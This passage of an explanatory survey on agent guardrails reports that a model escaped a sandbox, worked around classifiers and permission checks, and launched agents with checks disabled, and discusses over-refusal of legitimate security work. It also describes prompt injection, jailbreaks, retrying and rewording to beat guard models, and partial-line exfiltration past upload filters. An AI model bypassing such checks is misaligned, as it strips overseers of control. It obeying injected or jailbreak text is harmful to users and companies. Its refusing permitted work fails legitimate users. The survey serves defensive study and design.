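Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard cut the mean attack success rate by 77.3%, while the mean share of harmless tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. Both means cover AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which test attacks by outsiders on honest users. The researchers also used AgentHarm to test StepGuard against malicious users. The table gives the results for an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model.

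| Guard | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 21.2% | 22.8% | 89.7% | 73.3% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, without guard training | 12.3% | 15.7% | 14.0% | 93.0% | 70.0% | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 92.8% | 70.0% | 58.4% |
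| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1% | 20.0% | 1.3% | 85.3% | 70.0% | 18.7% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 9.3% | 3.4% | 90.7% | 66.7% | 52.8% |

Even for prompt injection, StepGuard's average combines two quite different results. On AgentDojo, it stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, without reducing task completion. On AgentDyn, it stopped about 56%, and task completion fell by 6.6 points.

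Against malicious users, StepGuard lowered the harm score from 22.8% to 3.4%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 70.9% to 52.8%. That 18-point drop compares with 2.8 points in the main result. ShieldAgent-THU, a guard model unrelated to the ShieldAgent guard agent, blocked even more, including most harmless work.

Malicious users are harder for a guard to handle because the agent is doing what the user asked. The guard, like AlignmentCheck, detects no mismatch between the request and the agent's actions, so it has to decide whether the request itself is acceptable.

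StepGuard was also trained on relatively few malicious instructions and jailbreaks, which made up 2.2% of the pool from which Zheng and colleagues drew its training data, compared with 62.9% for instructions hidden in outside material. When they added 1,000 examples of harmful requests in a side experiment, accuracy on steps from AgentHarm rose by 8.3 points to about 82%, with almost no loss on steps from AgentDojo. More varied training data would probably help, although they did not test the version trained with these examples in a working agent.

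Zheng and colleagues did not test StepGuard against attackers who adapt to it, so its performance against them remains unknown. Most AgentHarm requests are openly malicious. A user could try different wordings until one passed, or invent an authorisation that the guard cannot check. An attacker may also be able to jailbreak the guard model itself, since it reads text that the attacker wrote. Mia and colleagues list several attacks designed to make a judge model misread harmful text.

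### Feedback instead of a halt

When a guard flags a call, the simplest response is to end the run, as Meta's LlamaFirewall does. Mou and colleagues propose returning the guard's analysis to the agent instead, so it can choose another action. They compared the two responses, using TS-Guard as the guard and GPT-4o as the agent in both cases.

| Response to a flag | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: user tasks completed | AgentHarm: harm score |
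|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% | 23.5% |
| Halt | 1.0% | 20.8% | 4.3% |
| Feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% | 6.0% |

Feedback prevented nearly as many attacks as halting and doubled the number of tasks completed. The agent even completed more tasks than it did without a guard, because the hidden instructions no longer diverted it. It needed an average of 3.8 steps instead of 6.4, though the feedback made its prompts 36% longer.

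With a smaller agent model, giving the agent the full analysis instead of only the rating lowered its harm score on AgentHarm from 11.1% to 6.8% and raised its refusal rate from 80% to 95%. The analysis seems to work partly by reminding the agent of its safety training.

The case for feedback is weaker when the user is malicious. An honest user's hijacked agent can return to its legitimate task, but a malicious user usually has no such task. Each explanation also helps the agent, or the user if the agent passes it on, find a version of the action that the guard will accept. In these tests, the harm score was only slightly higher with feedback than with a halt. But Mou and colleagues used only AgentHarm's harmful tasks, so they did not measure how either response affected honest users with similar requests, and their simulated users did not exploit the feedback.

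### How a guard agent tests a call against rules

A guard model learns what counts as unsafe mostly from its training. A company may have rules that no general training set contains, such as which staff may open which database. Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) present GuardAgent as the first agent built to protect other agents. It takes rules like these in plain language and turns them into a program.

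1. The operator supplies the rules and a description of what the agent does and how it records its actions.
2. When the agent proposes an action, GuardAgent looks in its memory for the most similar past cases. It measures similarity by how many single-character edits would turn one text into the other.
3. A language model reads the rules, the request, the agent's log and those past cases, and writes a plan for the check.
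4. The model turns the plan into code, using a set of ready-made functions.
5. GuardAgent runs the code, which allows or denies the action and lists the reasons for any denial.

In one example, a hospital administrator asks for a patient's lab results, but the rules do not let administrators use the lab database. The code checks each database the agent tries to open against a list of those open to administrators. The lab database is not on the list, so the code denies the request.

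Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on 316 hospital requests from physicians, nurses and administrators, and it judged more than 98% correctly. On 200 web tasks with six rules, such as no car rental without a driving licence, it judged more than 83% correctly. It needed no training, and adding a rule requires only a new line of text.

These tests suit the method unusually well, because every rule depends on a recorded fact such as a job or an age. Code can look up whether a user has a driving licence, but it can't look up whether a request for a list of administrator accounts is part of an audit or a theft. The facts also have to come from a source that the user cannot edit. If GuardAgent took an employee's role from the ticket, a false claim would pass the check perfectly. And although code gives the same result each time it runs, a language model writes that code and can misread the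 rule. (Where a rule is as simple as the hospital's, ordinary access permissions could enforce it without any model.)

Two guard agents from 2025 reduce the work of writing rules. AGrail generates a safety checklist and adapts it to the situation. ShieldAgent (Mia and colleagues) extracts rules from policy documents, links them to the actions they govern and formally verifies whether the agent's behaviour complies. It can still miss dangers that the documents don't cover or that leave no trace in the agent's log. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard agent that keeps adding new jailbreaks to its own records, but this agent screens chat messages and answers instead of actions.

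### Accuracy and delay compared

Mou and colleagues compared AGrail with TS-Guard on the same steps. The scores are F1.

| Guard | AgentHarm steps | AgentDojo steps | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 84.8 | 56.6 | 1.98 s |
| AGrail, running on GPT-4o | 85.8 | 58.1 | 8.75 s |
| TS-Guard | 90.2 | 86.2 | 1.36 s |

AGrail's extra reasoning improved on plain GPT-4o by only about one point and took more than four times as long. Mou and colleagues estimated that ShieldAgent takes about 10 seconds per check, based on its published description because its code was not available to them.

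The comparison somewhat favours TS-Guard because its developers also built the test, and because they designed TS-Guard for general tool calls, while guard agents mostly serve particular kinds of agent with their own rules. A hospital with strict access rules might well get better results from GuardAgent, but for general use a small trained model appears both faster and more accurate.

StepGuard is faster still. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it took 0.6 seconds per check, compared with 0.9 seconds for TS-Guard. It made about four checks per AgentDojo task and accounted for 7% of the total time. Over 50 tool calls, StepGuard would add about 30 seconds and AGrail more than seven minutes. A seven-minute delay may be acceptable for an overnight job, but hardly for an employee waiting for a reply. A company could still reserve a slow guard agent for rare and serious actions, such as changing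 who has administrator rights.

### How errors add up over a run

The chance of a false positive grows with the number of calls in a run, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated tries. If a check wrongly flags 1% of safe calls and its errors are independent, a run of 50 safe calls has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of being interrupted at least once.

| False positive rate per call | 4 calls | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
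|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

The first column is close to the length of an AgentDojo task. A guard that interrupts 4% of harmless runs at that length would interrupt 39% of runs with 50 calls, so a good result on a short benchmark is weak evidence that a guard will do well on long runs. To interrupt no more than 5% of 50-call runs, a guard needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% per call. TS-Guard's rate of 7% on AgentDojo steps is far higher, although it should be lower in runs that contain no attack. Mou and colleagues found that many guards flag harmless calls just because the history contains a hidden instruction.

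False flags tend to cluster in work such as security audits, so the actual share of interrupted runs would probably be lower than in the table. Feedback also makes false flags less disruptive. If the agent recovers from nine in ten false flags by rewording or explaining its action, only 0.1% of calls interrupt the run, and the share of 50-call runs interrupted drops from 39% to 5%.

Letting the agent retry after a flag also helps an attacker. Suppose the guard misses 10% of harmful calls. If the first flag ends the run, a harmful call gets through 10% of the time. If the agent can try five times, and each try is independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Allowing one retry before halting would keep it to 19% and still let many honest runs recover. An attack that needs several harmful calls is less likely to succeed, because the guard has to catch only one of them, but making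 a payment or leaking a password usually takes a single call.

Checking fewer calls also reduces false flags. If only 10 of the 50 calls change, send or delete something, checking just those cuts the share of interrupted runs to about 10%. Calls that only read data, such as opening a password file, would then go unchecked, so the operator has to add sensitive files to the list of what gets checked. Mia and colleagues recommend a similar mix of light, continuous monitoring and stronger checks at high-risk points.

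### Single steps or whole trajectories?

TS-Guard and StepGuard judge each call before it runs, taking into account everything that came before it. Checking a call in isolation can also prevent harm, but the call may look innocent until a later one reveals its purpose. A guard that waits for the whole trajectory has all the evidence, but by then the actions have already run. If an employee asks the IT-support agent to copy a database and then to upload the copy to a private account, a guard that considers earlier calls may reasonably allow the copy and still stop the upload.

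A guard model that judges whole agent runs well may still judge single steps poorly. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, AgentDoG, a guard model designed to diagnose agent runs, classified 74% of whole runs correctly but only 53% of single steps. An ordinary model of the same size scored 71% on runs and 79% on steps. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on equal numbers of runs and steps, and it scored 83% on runs and 85% on steps. In an earlier stage of training, adding labels for unfinished runs raised its accuracy on finished runs from 80% to 84%.

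On 100 hand-checked agent runs from a separate Nvidia dataset, StepGuard classified 82% correctly, compared with 57% for AgentDoG and 56% for TS-Guard. It wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe runs. That error rate would be too high for automatically suspending accounts, but it could be tolerable for choosing which runs a person should review.

Using both kinds of check makes sense because the step check blocks harmful calls and the trajectory check finds what the step check missed. The company can then undo the damage, investigate the user or improve the guard. Reviewing the trajectory every ten calls or so, instead of only at the end, would also let the harness stop a run while harm is still building up.

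The length of the history limits both in practice. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, and a few long web pages or log files would exceed that. The operator then has to shorten the history, which may remove the early step that makes the current one suspicious. Even a full history would not connect a copy requested in one ticket with an upload requested in another.

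## What do permissions and sandboxes prevent when the model has been jailbroken?

Guard models sometimes misjudge a tool call, so an attacker who can retry has several chances to get a harmful call approved. Ordinary access controls avoid this problem because they do not depend on a judgement made when the call happens.

A jailbroken agent can still misuse any permission it has. How much permissions and sandboxes prevent therefore depends on how closely the permissions fit the job and on who controls them.

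### Limits that the model cannot change

Least privilege is the starting point. The IT-support agent needs to read error logs, archive old files and restart reports on four servers, so its account should have only those rights. An administrator account would be easier to set up, but any successful jailbreak would then give the attacker control of the servers.

Permissions can also expire. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting access only when a task requires it and revoking it immediately afterwards, though it notes that this works poorly for recurring jobs. A short-lived credential is a login that stops working after, say, 15 minutes. A jailbroken agent could misuse it until it expires, but a stolen copy would be useless after that.

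An allowlist names the permitted tools, commands or destinations and blocks everything else. As *Sapien* (2026) points out, a list of tool names alone stops an attack only if the attacker needs a tool that the task does not. For example, an agent that has to send email can send it to anyone unless the list also restricts recipients.

Spending and rate limits cap the damage a jailbroken agent can do through permitted actions. If a customer-service agent can refund at most $50 at a time, three times a day per customer, a jailbreak costs the company at most $150 per customer account per day. An attacker with 100 accounts could still take $15,000 a day, so the company also needs a limit on total refunds across all accounts.

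A sandbox can block legitimate work as well as harm. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that read files containing hidden malicious instructions. A sandbox without network access prevented all the harm they measured. It also blocked every harmless task that required an upload, so the agent completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another.

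They then let a program outside the sandbox send the agent's requests to one approved service. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to an upload, because the rule checked only where the data was going. A further check for lines copied from secret files let all the harmless uploads through, but two attacks evaded it by sending only part of a line.

A stricter rule, which required the exact text of the expected status report, stopped both attacks it was tested against but also rejected reports with harmless formatting differences. Allowing for those differences solved the problem, although this version was tested in only four runs. The test also favoured the rule, because a company can specify the text of a status report in advance but not that of an ordinary email.

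### How Progent checks a tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that enforces written rules on the tool calls an agent proposes. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool depending on their arguments, such as the recipient of a message.

1. It finds the rules for that tool.
2. It blocks the call if a "forbid" rule matches.
3. It runs the call if an "allow" rule matches.
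4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call and normally returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

No model takes part in this check, but a model does write the rules. It drafts a policy from the user's request before the agent starts, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could try to trick this model into granting wider permissions, so Progent compares the set of calls that the current policy allows, *A*(*P*), with the set that the new policy would allow, *A*(*P*′). If

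*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

the change grants nothing new and takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. A logic solver makes the comparison, so persuasive wording cannot affect it. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tried Progent on two prompt-injection tests. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. According to Singh and Srinivasa, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with Progent fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without attacks and rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. These results are for a setting that automatically approved every expansion. When a person reviewed the policies instead, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero.

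All of these attacks came from outsiders, and Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that the user is benign. If a malicious employee asks for a copy of the password file, the model that drafts the policy may well write a rule that allows it. Stopping this employee requires what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, which the organisation writes in advance and which take priority over the rules drafted for each task.

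*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language with a similar safeguard. Every action must fall within both the user's permissions and a separate ceiling set by the application. Agenra also supports lookups in trusted records and limits on use. It counts each attempt before the tool runs, so failed attempts also count toward the limit.

### A policy for the IT-support agent

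The company in the earlier example could write a fixed policy like this one. Its simplified notation combines rules like Progent's with limits and lookups like Agenra's.

```
FORBID  change_logging
ALLOW   search_handbook, save_note, close_ticket
ALLOW   read_errors(server)      if server is one of the four
ALLOW   archive_logs(server)     if server is one of the four
ALLOW   restart_report(server)   if server is one of the four
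                                 limit: 3 per ticket
ALLOW   send_email(to, text)     if to = directory address of LOGIN
                                 limit: 3 per ticket
ALLOW   list_admins()            if the audit register shows an
                                 open audit assigned to LOGIN
                                 limit: 1 per day
ASK     delete_files(server)     if server is one of the four
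                                 approver: the server's owner
BLOCK   everything else
```

LOGIN is the name the employee used to sign in to the ticket system. The policy software reads it directly from that system, and neither the employee nor the model can change it. The agent also has no permission to edit the staff directory or the audit register.

The policy replaces the agent's general command tool with a few narrow functions, because an agent allowed to run any command or script could do almost anything. The agent has no function for reading password files, and the archive function itself keeps logs for the period the handbook requires.

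Suppose an employee with the login jmarsh files a ticket asking for a list of all administrator accounts. She falsely claims that she is carrying out the annual access audit and that her manager has approved the request.

1. The claim persuades the model, which calls `list_admins()`.
2. The policy software takes the name jmarsh from the ticket system and looks for it in the audit register.
3. It finds no open audit assigned to her and blocks the call.
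4. She replies with an invented audit number and says the matter is urgent. The model calls the function again, and the lookup gives the same result.
5. The model tries to find the list through another tool. No rule matches, so the software blocks that call too.

The jailbreak worked on the model at step 1, but nothing that jmarsh writes can affect the lookup.

She would get through if the rule instead read "allow `list_admins(role)` if role = auditor" and the model filled in the role. The model would copy "auditor" from the ticket, and the check would pass every time.

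The manager's approval also has to come from the manager's own login and apply to a specific action. In Agenra, the agent cannot issue approvals, and each approval covers one exact call and expires when used. If the agent edits an approved message, the approval no longer applies.

Asking a model to judge the evidence is a poor substitute for this lookup. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guard model trained to recognise unsafe content allowed 72 of 80 actions that the authorisation records prohibited. A general model, Qwen3.5-27B, made no mistakes on that test. But on 1,215 requests taken from examples for two ordinary policy engines, it wrongly approved one and wrongly denied ten. The engines decide all eleven correctly. The authorisation test also supplied the records as fact, whereas a ticket contains only the employee's own claims.

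The lookup relies on existing records, so someone who steals a real auditor's login would get the list, and an honest auditor would have to wait if nobody had registered the audit.

Changing a policy can also have unexpected effects. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, a task's first permission lets the agent delete file B once, and its second lets it delete file A once. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, although the original policy allowed it to delete both files. It can also now delete A a second time, which the original policy forbade.

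### When the attacker owns the computer

The policy stops jmarsh because the company runs the ticket system, the policy software and the servers. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) makes this kind of assumption explicit. It considers a fully compromised model that tries every available attack, but it trusts the policy, the tools and the approval system. It also treats the user's request as the only reliable statement of what the agent should do.

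An attacker who runs an agent on their own computer can delete its permission rules, switch off the sandbox, supply stolen credentials and approve every action. These controls then do little to prevent misuse, however well they are built.

Auto mode, the automatic approval system in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is designed never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside service. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a user who wants to send them can leave auto mode or run the command directly. This is reasonable for a tool that protects its user from accidents, but auto mode will not stop a user who intends harm.

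If a criminal uses such an agent to attack a hospital, the hospital's access controls still matter, as they would against a human intruder. On the attacker's side, the remaining guardrails are the model's training and whatever the provider runs on its own computers, including classifiers and identity checks. If the attacker runs a downloaded model, the provider's systems are not involved.

### Why separating instructions from data does not stop a malicious user

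Some systems are designed to keep instructions in a web page or file from taking control of an agent. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models. One turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program. The other extracts information from untrusted material but cannot change the plan. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and who may access it, and checks both against the rules before every tool call.

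If the IT-support agent used CaMeL, a hidden line in an error log could not add a new step such as "email the password file", because the log would only supply data to an existing plan. But if jmarsh asked for the file in her ticket, her request would go straight to the model that writes the plan. CaMeL would treat the resulting steps as trusted instructions, and only a rule about the password file could stop them.

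In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) identify trust in the user's message as a gap and propose screening that message for suspicious wording. Screening would help with some attacks, but it adds a fallible filter to a design whose main strength is that it doesn't need one.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes a simpler approach. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

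- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should have human supervision or some other reliable check. The IT-support agent has all three because it reads error logs containing text from strangers, works on company servers and sends email. The company could remove the first property by letting the agent read only material written by employees. That would block text from strangers but not from jmarsh, who is an employee. Letting the agent email only the person who filed the ticket would not help either, because she is the one who wants the data.

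The company could instead treat every employee's ticket as untrustworthy input. The agent would then need supervision for nearly all its useful work, and the employee who made the request could not provide it. Meta says the rule is not enough to protect against several other threats, including "attacker uplift", the extra capability that an agent gives an attacker.

Both designs therefore protect better against prompt injection than against jailbreaks by users. With prompt injection, the source of an instruction shows that the agent should not follow it. As *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out, a user who attempts a jailbreak has already passed the check on source, and the problem is what they ask for.

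### Do people read what they approve?

Human approval is the usual safeguard for actions the company cannot undo, such as deleting files or sending payments, but it works only if the person approving them pays attention.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a practice environment without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

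The testers had no real project to protect, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, the result fits other evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions. Most of those actions are probably safe, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

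*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The reports show that both the number of prompts and their wording matter, but not how often approval prevents harm, because they cover only failures.

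Asking users fewer and clearer questions would probably help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions. This may be because they disagree with plans more often, but they evidently read them. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task, although the approvers were simulated.

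A malicious user will approve their own request, so the policy for the IT-support agent requires the server's owner to approve deletions. The company should also limit how many requests an employee can make, because each retry gives the owner another chance to approve a deletion by mistake.

### Automatic approval

A model can take over approving an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version from March 2026. Fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A fast classifier checks the rest, and a slower reasoning step reviews whatever it flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so neither can persuade it to approve a call.

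That version blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

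Independent results are worse when the limits of a task are unclear. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on ordinary maintenance jobs and recorded which actions their automatic checkers approved. Some actions went beyond the job, such as deleting a colleague's files during a cleanup. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions, Qwen Code's 28 of 35 and Codex's 78 of 84.

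This is consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's test, because the commands there were clearly dangerous. In the maintenance jobs, 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so a reviewer who didn't already know the rule could not have applied it reliably.

Like AlignmentCheck, auto mode offers little protection against a malicious user, because it compares the agent's actions with what the user wants. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous (excessive initiative, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model), but a malicious user is not one of them. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Ajar* that auto mode allowed every call they tried when the user's message instructed the agent to make it.

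### What the protection costs

Most tests record only what an agent happened to do. Sharma and colleagues instead asked what each defence would have allowed, which is the more useful question once a model has been jailbroken and may try anything. They took 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, generated calls that the tasks did not need, and measured

*L* = Σ *w*(*c*) · *a*(*c*) / Σ *w*(*c*).

Here *a*(*c*) is 1 if the defence allows the unneeded call *c* and 0 if it blocks the call. The weight *w*(*c*) ranges from 1 for a reversible action such as reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or other people. For the results in the table, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or judged the calls. AC4A is an access-control system in which a model writes the permissions once per task.

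| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm (*L*) | Injected attacks it would permit | Harmless tasks completed without it | Harmless tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tool names | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
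| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |

The values of *L* for AC4A, Progent and CaMeL are too close to rank, but the systems differ greatly in how much they interfere with legitimate tasks. Progent blocked none of the tasks tested, while AC4A blocked more than a third of them. Auto mode interfered little but let through far more harmful calls. Its figures are only roughly comparable with the others because they exclude calls that its own agent refused to propose.

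Progent's rules were looser than its low attack success rate suggests. In one task, the agent had to change a rent payment to 1,200, but Progent would also have allowed 0 or 12,000. An agent that follows its instructions would never try either amount, but a jailbroken one might.

Tighter rules don't have to make an agent less useful. Sharma and colleagues also built a set of rules from the correct solutions. These rules allowed 0.2% of unneeded calls, weighted by harm, and an average of 91% of the calls that a task required. Nobody knows the correct solution to a new task in advance, but a company with a narrow, repetitive workflow can come close to knowing it.

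Stating the limits of a task can also reduce both kinds of error at once. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying whose files or which systems the agent could change. The checkers then approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked 2–3% of legitimate ones, down from 10–42%. The added sentences contained the same rules the researchers used to judge the results, so vaguer ones would help less. If the user is malicious, the company would have to supply these limits itself, because the user writes the request.

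## Which guardrails suit coding, browser and customer-service agents?

A company can state the limits of some jobs far more precisely than those of others. A refund policy fits in a few lines of code, but no short rule separates a security engineer testing a website from an intruder probing it. Agents also differ in when they may do damage: a coding agent when it writes a file, a browser agent when it presses a button, and a customer-service agent when it sends a payment.

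### Coding agents

Someone who jailbreaks a coding agent usually wants a harmful program, such as spyware, or help with breaking into other people's computers. Criminals already use coding agents for both. Limiting which commands the agent may run doesn't prevent the first, because the agent only has to write the program, and the attacker can then copy the file and run it anywhere. In a break-in, the agent runs harmful commands against someone else's system, but the attacker often owns the computer that the agent runs on and can remove any local check. The remaining guardrails are the model's own refusal and the provider's classifiers.

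Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, tested how often refusal fails in coding agents and whether the resulting programs work. They gave agents built on seven models malicious programming tasks in three settings:

- an empty folder, with 182 requests to write a malicious program from scratch
- a folder containing one malicious file with a piece missing (100 tasks)
- a malicious project of several files with one function missing (180 tasks).

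The researchers then checked whether the agent complied, whether the result was harmful, and whether the code was free of syntax errors and ran to the end. They used a model to label compliance and harm, and its labels matched their own on nearly all of 100 samples.

In the empty folder, the agents complied with 61% of requests. They produced something harmful for 58%, harmful code without syntax errors for 52%, and harmful code that ran for 27%. Fewer than half of the harmful programs worked, but this is weak protection because a user can ask the agent to fix the errors. The test also counted a program as working only if it finished cleanly, which spyware that runs in the background may never do.

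With one malicious file in the folder, the stronger models complied almost every time, and 71% of results on average were harmful. In the larger projects, the figure was 75%, and 32% of results ran. Filling in a missing function looks like ordinary programming, which may be why so few agents refused. However, the attacker in these two settings already had nearly all of the malicious program, so the agent contributed much less than in the empty folder. The judge also read the completed files, so its verdict may partly reflect the attacker's own code. The rise from 58% to 75% is therefore poor evidence that agents do more harm in larger projects, though it is better evidence that malicious code in the surrounding files rarely leads an agent to refuse.

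Saha and colleagues also tested the same models outside an agent and found that wrapping a model in an agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average. In the logs, some models refused at first and then complied while planning or using tools, much like the browser agents that apologised and then began the task anyway. The ratio alone does not show how large the risk is, since it could mean a rise from 5% to 8% or from 50% to 80%. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Most of these tests used OpenHands, but the researchers saw similar trends with SWE-Agent and OpenAI's Codex, so the problem is not limited to one agent framework.

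Saha and colleagues argue for agent designs that preserve the model's refusals. The simplest way is to end the run at the first refusal. A guard model would also have to read the whole project, because a request such as "complete the missing function" doesn't show whether the task is harmful. That is harder, because many projects are far longer than the inputs that guards such as TS-Guard were trained on.

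### Refusing attackers without hindering defenders

Security engineers scan networks, look for software flaws and write code that exploits them, to find out what an intruder could do. A coding agent that refuses all of this is useless to them. Anthropic therefore tests models on legitimate requests as well as malicious ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report from July, describes a test with 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware or software that secretly monitors someone, and 61 dual-use or benign ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each model received every request ten times in Claude Code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, repeats the test with some changes.

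| Model | Malicious requests refused, July | Malicious requests refused, September | Dual-use and benign requests completed, July | Dual-use and benign requests completed, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | not reported | 99.8% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 90.7% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 83.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
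| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not reported | 90.3% | not reported | 98.4% |

These figures are for the models without the classifiers that Anthropic adds in its products, so an attacker would normally face more than this.

The differences between models are too small to rank them. Opus 5's refusal rate fell by more than five percentage points between the two reports, which Anthropic attributes to changes in the test, and no two models in the July test differed by that much.

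The July figures illustrate how a model that refuses slightly more malicious requests can also fail many more legitimate users. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests about security, of which 100 are malicious. At those rates, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 92 of the malicious requests and Opus 4.8 about 89. Sonnet 5 would also fail to help with roughly 840 of the 9,900 legitimate requests, compared with about 18 for Opus 4.8. The September figures for Sonnet 5 would reduce the 840 to about 300. The test uses only sensitive requests, so mistakes would be far rarer in ordinary programming.

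A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, moved in the opposite direction. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it helped with dual-use and benign security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often.

Anthropic ran each request ten times but reports only the average, which does not show how much an attacker could gain by retrying. If Mythos 5.1 had a 9.7% chance of agreeing to each malicious request on every independent try, ten tries would succeed at least once on about 64% of the requests, and the provider would need to limit retries. If it always agreed to the same six of the 61 requests and always refused the rest, retrying would gain nothing, and more training on those six would help.

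One refusal test is also not enough to choose a model by. In the September coding test, Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5. But in Anthropic's automated audit of long, varied scenarios, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Someone posing as a security engineer would be likely to make such claims.

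Anthropic tries to draw a firmer line between attack and defence. Its classifiers on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic says attackers more commonly work from the compiled form. The rule is easy to apply, but it does not protect open-source software, whose code attackers can also read, and it blocks defenders who need to examine a product they did not write.

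Anthropic has extended such safeguards beyond its most capable models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model to have them.

Checking who the user is helps when an honest and a malicious user write identical requests, which the model cannot tell apart. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Vetting organisations would not stop a dishonest employee of an approved one, or someone with a stolen login.

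A company that runs a coding agent for its own staff has more options because it controls the sandbox and the permissions, but the sandbox can still fail. In external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. In under 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally, Anthropic also found the model working around classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with the checks switched off. The model was trying to finish its user's task in these cases, but a malicious user could ask for the same behaviour. A company therefore needs to put the permission checks where the agent cannot change them and keep the sandbox software up to date.

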